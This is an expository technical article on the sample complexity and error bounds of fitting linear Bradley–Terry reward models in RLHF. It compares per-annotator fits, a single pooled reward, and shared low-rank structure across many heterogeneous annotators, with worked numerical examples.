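# Error bounds for learning linear Bradley–Terry rewards from many heterogeneous annotators

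## One linear reward per annotator, and the error bound for a single one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgments of its output. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the version behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The developers pre-train a language model on text, sample several responses to a prompt, and have a human labeler rank them. They fit a reward model to the rankings, which is a function that assigns a number to each prompt-response pair, and then fine-tune the language model to produce responses with high reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the usual reason for collecting comparisons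 rather than scores, which is that people find it far easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score.

Standard practice is to fit one reward to everybody's answers. That is awkward when people disagree for reasons that persist. Someone who likes short answers will go on liking short answers, and a second person who likes long ones isn't making mistakes. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, instead keep the record of who made each comparison and estimate a separate reward for each annotator. (Their word is "party". An annotator in this sense is any persistent source of comparisons with one reward of its own, so it can also be a stakeholder group on whose behalf several people answer.)

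Learning a separate reward for each annotator requires more data, because each reward is estimated from only that annotator's answers. An error bound quantifies how much data is needed. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within a stated distance of the truth. That distance depends on the number of comparisons and the number of unknowns. The bounds for many annotators build on the one for a single annotator.

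### The model

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns rewards into choice probabilities. An annotator with reward function $R$ prefers response $a_1$ to response $a_0$ on prompt $s$ with probability

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability of choosing each response depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it a 98% chance.

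The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item a separate score. This works for chess players, who play repeatedly, but not for language models, where nearly every response is new. The reward therefore has to be computed from properties that responses share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes Bradley–Terry estimation (one score per item) from Bradley–Terry regression (scores computed from features), and argues that reward modeling is regression.

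The features come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. Feed it a prompt and a response, and out comes a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers. Annotator $m$'s reward is then linear in those numbers:

$$R_m(s,a) = \langle \theta_m, \phi(s,a) \rangle .$$

All annotators share $\phi$, which is known and fixed. Each annotator $m$ also has their own unknown vector $\theta_m$, often called a linear head because it replaces the last layer.

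There are $M$ annotators with $n$ comparisons each. If their tastes are related, then $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$, where the $d \times r$ matrix $U$ is the same for everyone and $\alpha_m$ contains annotator $m$'s $r$ personal weights. Here $r$ is the number of directions that all the $\theta_m$ have in common. It is not needed yet, because a single annotator has no one to share directions with.

Fixing the features is a simplification, because the linear bound then covers only learning the last layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI kept training the features during InstructGPT's reward learning. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

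### Fitting it is logistic regression

The feature difference of a pair is $X = \phi(s,a_1) - \phi(s,a_0)$. Since the reward is linear, the reward gap is $\langle \theta, X\rangle$, and the annotator answers "$a_1$ is better" ($y = 1$) with probability $\sigma(\langle \theta, X\rangle)$. This is logistic regression with $X$ as the covariates. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that the regression is unusual in having no intercept.

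The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the parameter under which the observed answers are most probable, i.e. the one that minimizes

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( y_i \log \sigma(\langle\theta,X_i\rangle) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma(-\langle\theta,X_i\rangle)\Big)$$

over all $\theta$ of length at most $B$. The function is convex, so a computer has no trouble finding the minimum. The question is how far $\hat\theta$ lies from the true $\theta^*$.

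"How far" needs a definition first. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_i X_i X_i^\top$ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences ($\Sigma_m$ when there are several annotators). The data norm of an error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ is $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma \Delta}$. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, write its square out in a way that makes the meaning plain:

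$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, X_i\rangle^2 .$$

Each term is the squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps on one pair in the data. A data norm of 0.5 therefore means that the predicted reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on pairs like those the annotator saw.

### The bound

Suppose feature vectors have length at most $L$. Zhu and colleagues prove that for some universal constant $C$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

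$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}} .$$

This is the form for an invertible $\Sigma$. Their general statement replaces $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma + \lambda I$ for any positive $\lambda$ and adds a penalty of order $\lambda B^2$. (Their lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, while the proof uses $2LB$. The proof is right: a reward can be as high as $LB$ or as low as $-LB$, so two of them can differ by $2LB$.)

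The proof is short, and it shows where each piece comes from. The estimate minimizes $\ell$, so $\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^*)$. Expand $\ell$ around $\theta^*$ to second order. The second derivative of $\ell$ along any vector $v$ is at least $\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$, which gives

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\langle \nabla \ell(\theta^*), \Delta\rangle \;\le\; \|\nabla \ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \|\Delta\|_\Sigma ,$$

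and hence $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The error is at most the noise in the gradient at the true parameter, divided by the curvature (up to the factor 2).

The noise is the gradient at $\theta^*$, which is the average of $-(y_i - p_i)X_i$, where $p_i$ is the true probability of the answer $y_i = 1$. Each $y_i - p_i$ has mean zero and variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/4. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the feature space so that the data are equally spread in every direction. After the rescaling, each of the $d$ directions contributes a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, because averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$. The expected squared noise is therefore at most $d/(4n)$, which explains the $d$ and the $1/n$ in the bound. The $\log(1/\delta)$ term is there because the bound holds with high probability instead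 of on average.

With $\lambda$ in the formula, a direction in which $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ counts as $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$ of a dimension. Directions in which the data hardly vary then count for almost nothing, but the formula also includes the penalty $\lambda B^2$. Language-model features vary much more in some directions than in others, so $d$ is best treated as an upper limit on the effective number of dimensions.

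Without further assumptions, no estimator can remove the factor of $d$ from the error bound. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the version with one free score for each of $d$ items. They show that, once $n$ is large enough, every estimator has a worst-case expected squared error of at least order $d/n$ in the data norm. Zhu and colleagues say that the same argument covers linear rewards, and Yao and colleagues also list $d/n$ as the optimal rate there. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on $d$ and $n$, but differ greatly in their dependence on the size of the rewards.

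### Why near-certain answers carry little information

The constant $\gamma$ is $p(1-p)$ for the most lopsided comparison the model allows. It is 1/4 if that comparison is a coin flip, and it shrinks like $e^{-g}$ as the largest possible reward gap $g = 2LB$ grows.

| Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
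| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 57 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 405 | 164,000 |

For example, suppose one pair has a true gap of 6 and another has a true gap of 8. In a hundred comparisons, the worse response wins 0.25 times on average in the first pair and 0.03 times in the second. An annotator will most likely give a hundred identical answers for each pair, and no statistical method can then tell 6 from 8. Shen and colleagues compare this to a world chess champion playing a beginner, where we learn little about either player from the result. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without limit if the rewards may be arbitrarily large, so a finite worst-case bound requires a cap such as $B$.

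Still, the last column of the table is much too gloomy for large samples. Statisticians measure how much a dataset says about a parameter by its Fisher information, which Shen and colleagues write for this model as

$$\mathcal I = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\, X_i X_i^\top ,$$

and for large $n$ the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is close to $\mathcal I^{-1}$. Each comparison enters with its own $p_i(1-p_i)$. One hopeless pair is one wasted question, and it does no harm to the others. Even if every pair were as lopsided as the model allows, $\mathcal I$ would be $n\gamma\Sigma$ and the expected squared error about $d/(\gamma n)$, with one factor of $\gamma$ where the bound has two. The second factor comes in because the proof combines the largest possible noise (a coin flip) with the smallest possible curvature (a foregone conclusion), and no single comparison has both. For planning purposes, a typical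 $p(1-p)$ and the Fisher information give a much better idea of the error than $\gamma^2$ does.

The formula also implies that a good pair to ask about has a somewhat uncertain outcome and a large feature difference in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly.

### Two features, one of them neglected

In a simple example with $d = 2$, the first feature is the length of a response and the second is whether it contains a safety warning. An annotator answers 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them the responses differ only in length, with $X = (1,0)$, and in the other 10 only in the warning, with $X = (0,1)$. The true parameter is $\theta^* = (0.4, 0.4)$, so the annotator mildly likes both features. The longer response, or the one with the warning, wins about 60% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.24 for every comparison.

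The covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01. By the Fisher information, the standard error of the length weight is $1/\sqrt{990 \times 0.24} \approx 0.065$, which is fine. The standard error of the warning weight is $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.24} \approx 0.65$, larger than the weight itself. (With ten answers the large-sample formula is only rough. Counting directly, the annotator prefers the response without the warning in six or more of the ten pairs about one time in six, and the estimate then has the wrong sign.)

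The total squared Euclidean error is about $0.0042 + 0.416 = 0.42$, nearly all of it from the warning. The squared data norm weights those two terms by 0.99 and 0.01, which gives about $0.0042 + 0.0042 = 0.0083$, fifty times less. The two directions contribute the same amount, and would for any split of the 1,000 comparisons that left a reasonable number on each side. This is why the bound can be stated in terms of $d$ and $n$, without describing which pairs the annotator saw. Shah and colleagues call the data norm the natural metric for the problem because it measures how well one can predict the outcome of a new comparison. Their guarantee for Euclidean distance also divides by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is 0.01 here.

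So the data norm is the right measure for predicting answers to more questions of the same sort, but it can be badly misleading for other purposes. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which $n-1$ comparisons concern one feature and a single comparison concerns another, whose true weight is $-1$. With probability about 0.27, the annotator's answer to that single comparison goes against the annotator's own taste. Maximum likelihood then gives the second feature a positive weight, and anyone who picks the response with the highest estimated reward is likely to pick one that has this feature. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes. In the data norm, however, the mistake becomes negligible as $n$ grows. The parameters in the example have length at most 2, so no weight can be off by more than 4, and the single comparison adds at most $16/n$ to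 the squared error.

### What no comparison reveals

Without the ten warning pairs, the second entry of $\Sigma$ would be zero. The data norm would then be zero for any error in the warning weight, however large, which is why it is strictly a semi-norm. The answers would contain no information about that weight.

No choice of comparisons can reveal the overall level of an annotator's rewards. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every gap, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged, which is why the model has no intercept. When both responses answer the same prompt, as they usually do, even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no probability. Shen and colleagues also allow comparisons across prompts, which could in principle determine the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's, but not the overall constant.

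With one free score per item, the problem is that all $d$ scores can shift together, so Shah and colleagues require the scores to add up to zero. Zhong and colleagues instead add a fixed constant $C_0$ to every annotator's reward, chosen large enough to make all rewards positive. The choice between these conventions is harmless for one annotator, since the best response is the same under either, but it can change which policy is best under a welfare measure that combines several annotators' rewards.

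One can divide all reward gaps by a "temperature" before applying $\sigma$, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 1. The data determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, so an annotator with strong tastes who clicks carelessly can give the same answers, and get the same $\hat\theta$, as one with mild tastes who clicks carefully.

### The benchmark: about d comparisons from every annotator

If we fit a separate reward for each of $M$ annotators, the single-annotator bound applies to each fit. For all $M$ guarantees to hold at once, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(M/\delta)$, which is about 10 for a thousand annotators and $\delta = 0.05$. This is small compared with $d$, so the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $d$ per annotator and $Md$ in total.

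For language models, Yao and colleagues describe feature spaces with $d$ in the thousands to millions, often far larger than the number of comparisons. If $d = 4{,}000$ and every comparison is close to a coin flip, which is a favorable assumption, the expected squared error is about $4d/n$. Predicting reward gaps to within 0.5 then requires $n = 16d = 64{,}000$ comparisons from each annotator, or 64 million for a thousand annotators.

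When $n < d$ and the feature differences are linearly independent, some $\theta$ fits all $n$ answers perfectly, even if the annotator chose each answer by flipping a coin. The likelihood then has no maximum at any finite $\theta$, and only the cap $B$ keeps the estimate finite.

The benchmark does not rule out decent accuracy from a sample only a few times larger than the number of features. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. The heads agreed with the labels of a common test set on 74% to 82% of pairs, though the labels came from another reward model and not from people. The accuracy was probably this high because it depends only on the sign of each reward gap, and an error smaller than the gap doesn't change the sign. Weighing one annotator's gain against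 another's loss also requires the sizes of the gaps, and 10,000 comparisons is already a lot to ask of one person.

The lower bound applies to every estimator, so reducing the number of comparisons needed per annotator requires a further assumption about $\theta$. Yao and colleagues assume that all but $k$ of its $d$ entries are zero, which lowers the optimal rate to $\frac{k}{n}\log(d/k)$. With $k = 20$ and $d = 4{,}000$, the numerator falls from 4,000 to roughly 106. That assumption is attractive when individual features have a clear meaning, such as the presence of a particular word, but it is less obviously plausible for the coordinates of a neural network's last layer.

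The assumption $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$ lets each annotator's estimate also use the other annotators' comparisons. If $U$ were known, each annotator would have $r$ unknown weights and a squared error of order $r/n$. Because $U$ is unknown, joint estimation must also learn its $dr$ entries from all $Mn$ comparisons. With $d = 4{,}000$, $r = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, a naive count that divides the entries of $U$ evenly among the annotators gives each one 40 entries plus 10 weights of their own, or 50 unknowns instead of 4,000.

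## What one reward fitted to everybody estimates

The low-rank assumption lets annotators share part of the estimation. Pooling goes further by ignoring who made each comparison and fitting a single parameter to all $Mn$ of them. With a thousand annotators, the pooled fit has a thousand times as much data as a fit to one annotator, for the same $d$ unknowns, so it converges quickly. But it can converge to a reward that is wrong for every annotator and for their average, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

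### The pooled fit averages probabilities

Suppose all annotators answer the same kinds of questions, $n$ each. In the pooled data, $a_1$ wins a comparison with feature difference $X$ with probability

$$\bar p(X) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^M \sigma\big(\langle \theta_m, X\rangle\big).$$

Fitting one reward to everybody means finding a single $\theta$ that makes $\sigma(\langle\theta,X\rangle)$ as close to $\bar p(X)$ as possible. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. We call the resulting parameter $\theta_{\text{pool}}$. An exact match is usually impossible because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves, a mixture of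 different Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. Even an exact match would only reproduce the averaged probabilities, and because $\sigma$ is curved, averaging probabilities is different from averaging rewards.

For example, let one third of annotators have a reward gap of +5 for response A over response B, and let the other two thirds have a gap of −1.5. The mean gap is $(5 - 1.5 - 1.5)/3 = +0.67$, so A has the higher average reward. The pooled probability that A wins is

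$$\tfrac13\,\sigma(5) + \tfrac23\,\sigma(-1.5) = \tfrac13 (0.993) + \tfrac23 (0.182) = 0.453,$$

and the reward gap that produces this probability is $\log(0.453/0.547) = -0.19$. The pooled reward therefore ranks B above A. A million more comparisons would only pin down −0.19 more precisely. A's supporters already choose A 99.3% of the time, and if their gap were 50 instead of 5, the pooled probability would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

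(This treats one person's 5 as comparable with another person's 1.5, which is an assumption of its own.)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example of this. A college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot leave the grant out, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

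When disagreement is milder, a Taylor expansion gives the size of the error. Let $\bar g$ be the mean reward gap on a pair and $v$ the variance of the gap across annotators. Shirali and colleagues expand the pooled probability as

$$\bar p \approx \sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac12 \sigma''(\bar g)\, v .$$

Dividing the correction by the slope $\sigma'(\bar g)$ turns it into an error in the reward gap:

$$\text{pooled gap} \;\approx\; \bar g - \tfrac12 \tanh(\bar g/2)\, v .$$

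Mild disagreement shrinks the pooled gap towards zero. If half the annotators have a gap of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the true mean is 1, but the exact pooled gap is 0.945 and the formula gives 0.942. In the example with A and B, $v$ is 9.4, and the formula gives −0.84 instead of −0.19. The sign is right, but the gaps are far too large for the expansion to be accurate.

### With three or more responses, pooling amounts to a voting rule

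Zhong and colleagues give an example with three responses. Half the population has rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half has 0, 1/2 and 1. For every pair, whatever one half prefers, the other half opposes with equal strength, so all the pooled probabilities are exactly 1/2. The pooled reward is then the same for all three responses, and B, the obvious compromise, looks no different from A or C. The average rewards are tied as well, at 1/2 each, so a utilitarian has no complaint. The loss falls on anyone who wants to maximize the minimum or the product of the two groups' rewards. Both criteria choose B over A or C, but applying them requires the two separate rewards. (A coin flip between A and C also gives each half 1/2 in expectation. B gives it for certain.)

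Pooling can also err in the other direction. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader who rate short, medium and long summaries at (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for the other two. Yet it wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons against either of them, so the pooled reward ranks it first. Against the long summary, two types rate it 1 higher and one type rates it 3 lower. A gap of 1 moves the choice probability 0.23 from 0.5, and a gap of 3 moves it only 0.45, so the two weak preferences together narrowly outweigh the strong one.

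Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general rule that covers both cases. Suppose every response has its own free score $\hat u(a)$, the data contain all pairs equally often, and the fit includes a small penalty on large scores. Then the pooled scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. The proof sets the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat u(a)$ to zero, which gives

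$$\sum_{b} \bar p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) + c\,\hat u(a)$$

for a positive constant $c$. The left side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The right side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher score.

With linear rewards, the same calculation yields only $d$ equations, one per feature, and the ranking can differ from the Borda count as well as from the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda order agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. This condition describes random error quite well, but not a minority with a strong taste for one particular response.

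A Borda count also depends on which alternatives the data contain. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types have rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for three responses. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, the second response also has the highest Borda count. At 4%, the first response has the highest count instead, although the rewards are the same and the data are unlimited in both cases. Using rewards estimated from American opinion polls, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how alternatives are sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions.

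Language-model data provide evidence too. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, so the labeling criterion corresponds to the discarded annotator identity. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the reward model trained on harmlessness alone gave the harmful answer the higher reward in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the mixture.

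### What pooling costs a group, and what it costs the average

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, bound the distance between the pooled reward and the reward of one group in the population. With two groups the argument takes two lines. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the data, then on any pair

$$\bar p - p_u = (1-\eta_u)(p_{\text{other}} - p_u).$$

The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, so a pooled reward that reproduces $\bar p$ must get the group's reward gap wrong by at least $4(1-\eta_u)\,|p_{\text{other}} - p_u|$. For the third of annotators who favor A in the first example, this bound is 2.2 and the actual error is 5.2. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or as its preferences differ more from everyone else's.

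Chakraborty and colleagues use a bound of this kind to derive what they call an impossibility result. A language model trained on the pooled reward must leave a gap between the reward a group gets and the reward it would get from a model trained on that group's reward alone. The theorem is narrower than its name suggests because it assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly, which is generally false. And when two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, however it was trained, so some of the gap comes from using one policy for everybody.

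Their experiment is more direct evidence against pooling. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with opposed tastes, trained one reward model on the mixture, and varied the proportions. With equal groups, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 72.8% and 48.8%, so accuracy for a minority of one third was already below chance. At ten to one, they were 71.6% and 42.0%.

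A fairer benchmark for a single policy is the best single policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the *distortion* of a method as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what was possible. Each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and a maximum $g$, so the ratio has a fixed zero point. Let

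$$D(g) = \frac g2 \cdot \frac{1+e^{-g}}{1-e^{-g}} .$$

If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(g)$ when there are many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most $D(g)^2$ for the pooled reward if the policy can move freely to the response with the highest reward.

| Largest reward gap $g$ | Best possible guarantee, $D(g)$ | Upper bound for the pooled reward, $D(g)^2$ |
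|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

In practice, fine-tuning limits the policy's KL divergence from the pre-trained model. Under that limit, the pooled reward's worst-case distortion grows exponentially in $g$. The example behind this result has three responses, including a popular one that dominates the comparisons but that the constrained policy can almost never produce. The pooled fit is accurate mainly on comparisons with the popular response and misorders the other two, which are the only ones that matter for the policy.

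Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to reward fitting, achieves $D(g)$ even under the KL limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of the pooled comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. But this method doesn't record who made which comparison either, and $D(g)$ is still greater than 1 because of the loss that comes from the data.

### What the annotators' identities add

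If each annotator compares responses A and B only once, no statistical method can distinguish between the following two populations. In the first, a third of annotators have a gap of +5 and two thirds have a gap of −1.5. In the second, everyone has a gap of −0.19. Both populations generate independent answers that favor A with probability 0.453, so the datasets have the same distribution for any number of annotators. Yet A has the higher average reward in the first population and B in the second.

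The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues uses the same idea with more responses. If 19.9% of the population has a reward of 5 for one special response and 0 for the rest, and everyone else has 0 for the special response and 0.5 for each of the others, every pooled comparison is 50–50. The special response has an average reward of 0.99 and the others 0.40, but the data would look the same if any other response were the special one. With many responses, a guess will almost always pick one of the others, whose average reward is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

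Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the ranking of responses by average reward under any continuous model of choice, even with only two responses and two types of annotator.

A second answer from each person makes it possible to distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. Suppose each annotator judges A against B twice, with independent errors. The chance of choosing A both times is the average of $p_m^2$, which is 0.351 in the divided population and 0.205 in the uniform one. A few hundred annotators are enough to detect this difference. Shirali and colleagues use second answers to correct pooled training. They fit a model of the joint probability of two answers by the same person, obtain the variance of $p_m$ from it, and use that variance to estimate the $v$ in the Taylor expansion above. The two answers may concern different prompts, which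 helps because people who see the same question twice may simply repeat their first answer. The correction is still an approximation, because two answers per person give the variance of people's choice probabilities but not their whole distribution.

Knowing the structure of the mixture can supply the rest. If the population consists of exactly two types, the unknowns for a single pair are the share of one type and the two choice probabilities. Three independent answers per person determine the averages of $p_m$, $p_m^2$ and $p_m^3$, which are enough to solve for all three unknowns, up to which type is called which. Gölz and colleagues build their lower bound on earlier work showing that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models can remain unidentifiable without such repeated answers. They also show that extra answers per person don't help ordinary voting rules. The bound $D(g)$ still applies to any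 rule that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other by majority, so a method has to use the correlations within each person's answers to do better.

If the types are known and one member of each judges every pair, the average reward can be identified with a method from Shirali and colleagues that uses only unanimous verdicts. Under Bradley–Terry, each type chooses A with odds $e^{\text{gap}}$. When the types answer independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors A are the product of these odds, so A wins with probability $\sigma(\text{sum of the gaps})$, and the sum is proportional to the average. In the first example (treated as three equal types with gaps of 5, −1.5 and −1.5), A wins 88% of the unanimous verdicts, but only 3.8% of verdicts are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss function that trains the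 policy directly on such data has to discard the non-unanimous verdicts. They suggest learning a reward for each type and averaging those instead.

Group membership is a weaker form of identity that a company may know from a user's account. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes one comparison per user and learns a policy that can serve different groups differently. With enough data, the algorithm achieves the guarantee $D(g)$ in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The distortion within a group approaches 1 if nearly all members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give that response. Using people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues measured an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. Knowing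 group membership doesn't improve the worst case if membership is unrelated to taste.

### When pooling is still the better choice

The worst case is a poor guide to how pooling typically performs. Shirali and colleagues also trained reward models on chatbot conversations with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The pooled model did reasonably well, agreeing with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, though the model trained on unanimous verdicts did better, at 93.9%.

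And separate fits have a serious weakness of their own, which is variance. To compare the two, suppose all annotators see similar pairs, so that they share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\kappa$ be a typical value of $p(1-p)$. When $n$ is large enough for the Fisher-information formula to hold, the average squared errors in the data norm are roughly

$$\text{separate fits: } \frac{d}{\kappa n}, \qquad\qquad \text{pooled fit: } b^2 + \frac{d}{\kappa M n}, \qquad b^2 = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \|\theta_m - \theta_{\text{pool}}\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

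Pooling has the smaller average error when

$$b^2 < \frac{d}{\kappa n}\Big(1 - \frac1M\Big), \qquad \text{or, for many annotators, when } n < \frac{d}{\kappa\, b^2}.$$

The bias term has two parts. With $\bar\theta$ for the average of the $\theta_m$,

$$b^2 = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\|\theta_m - \bar\theta\|_\Sigma^2 + \|\bar\theta - \theta_{\text{pool}}\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

The first part is plain disagreement, which any common reward would have to bear, and the second is the extra error from averaging probabilities.

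If $d = 4{,}000$, $\kappa = 1/4$, and annotators' reward gaps typically differ from the pooled ones by 1 ($b^2 = 1$), a pooled reward predicts an annotator's choices better than a reward fitted to that annotator alone until the annotator has answered about 16,000 questions. If the gaps differ by only 0.5, the crossover comes at 64,000. Hardly anyone will answer that many questions, so with thousands of features and no further assumptions, the pooled reward will usually predict better. With $d = 10$ and $b^2 = 1$, the crossover comes at 40 questions.

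The comparison averages over annotators, so pooling can hurt a minority far from $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ even when it helps on average. It also concerns individual rewards. There is more reason to avoid pooling when estimating the average reward $\bar\theta$, because averaging many separate fits largely cancels their random errors (provided $n$ is large enough for each fit to be nearly unbiased), while pooling leaves the distance between $\bar\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{pool}}$.

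Pooling within clusters of similar annotators is a compromise between one common reward and personal ones. On some real datasets, a common reward does as well as personal rewards. The shared low-rank structure instead keeps a separate reward for each annotator and reduces the variance. If $U$ were known and $r = 10$, $r$ would replace $d$ in the crossover formula. At $b^2 = 1$, personal rewards would then become more accurate than the pooled one after about 40 comparisons per annotator instead of 16,000.

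## The shared low-rank model and the conditions that identify it

The figure of 40 comparisons applies when $U$ is already known. In practice, $U$ must be estimated from the same comparisons as everything else. The annotators' answers determine only part of $U$, and only under conditions that a real population of annotators may not meet.

### r directions for everybody, r weights for each person

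The model is

$$\theta_m = U\alpha_m, \qquad U \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r}, \quad U^\top U = I_r, \quad \alpha_m \in \mathbb{R}^r .$$

The columns of $U$ are $r$ perpendicular directions of unit length in feature space. Written side by side, the $M$ reward parameters form a $d \times M$ matrix $\Theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M)$ of rank at most $r$, hence the name "low-rank". Moving $U$ to the other side of the inner product gives

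$$R_m(s,a) = \langle \alpha_m,\, U^\top \phi(s,a) \rangle .$$

The matrix $U^\top$ maps the $d$ features of a response to $r$ scores that are the same for every annotator. Annotators differ only in how they weight these scores, so two responses with equal scores get equal rewards from every annotator, even if their features differ.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to collaborative ranking, where each user has compared only a few items. Collaborative ranking fills in the rest of a large table of users and items by assuming that the table has low rank. *LoRe* applies the same idea to rewards computed from features.

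In the earlier example with two features, only 10 of the 1,000 questions were about safety warnings, so the standard error of the warning weight was 0.65. Now suppose other people's answers had established that everyone weights the two features equally, so that $r = 1$ and $U = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. All 1,000 answers then help estimate a single unknown number, and both weights have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000 \times 0.24} \approx 0.065$. The estimate of this person's warning weight now comes almost entirely from their answers about length.

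The earlier count of 50 unknowns per annotator was for a thousand annotators. In general, separate rewards have $Md$ parameters in total and the shared model has $dr + Mr$, so the saving depends on $M$. With $d = 4{,}000$ and $r = 10$ as before:

| Annotators $M$ | Separate rewards, $Md$ | Shared structure, $dr + Mr$ | Shared structure, per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,000 | 40,100 | 4,010 |
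| 100 | 400,000 | 41,000 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 50,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 40 million | 140,000 | 14 |

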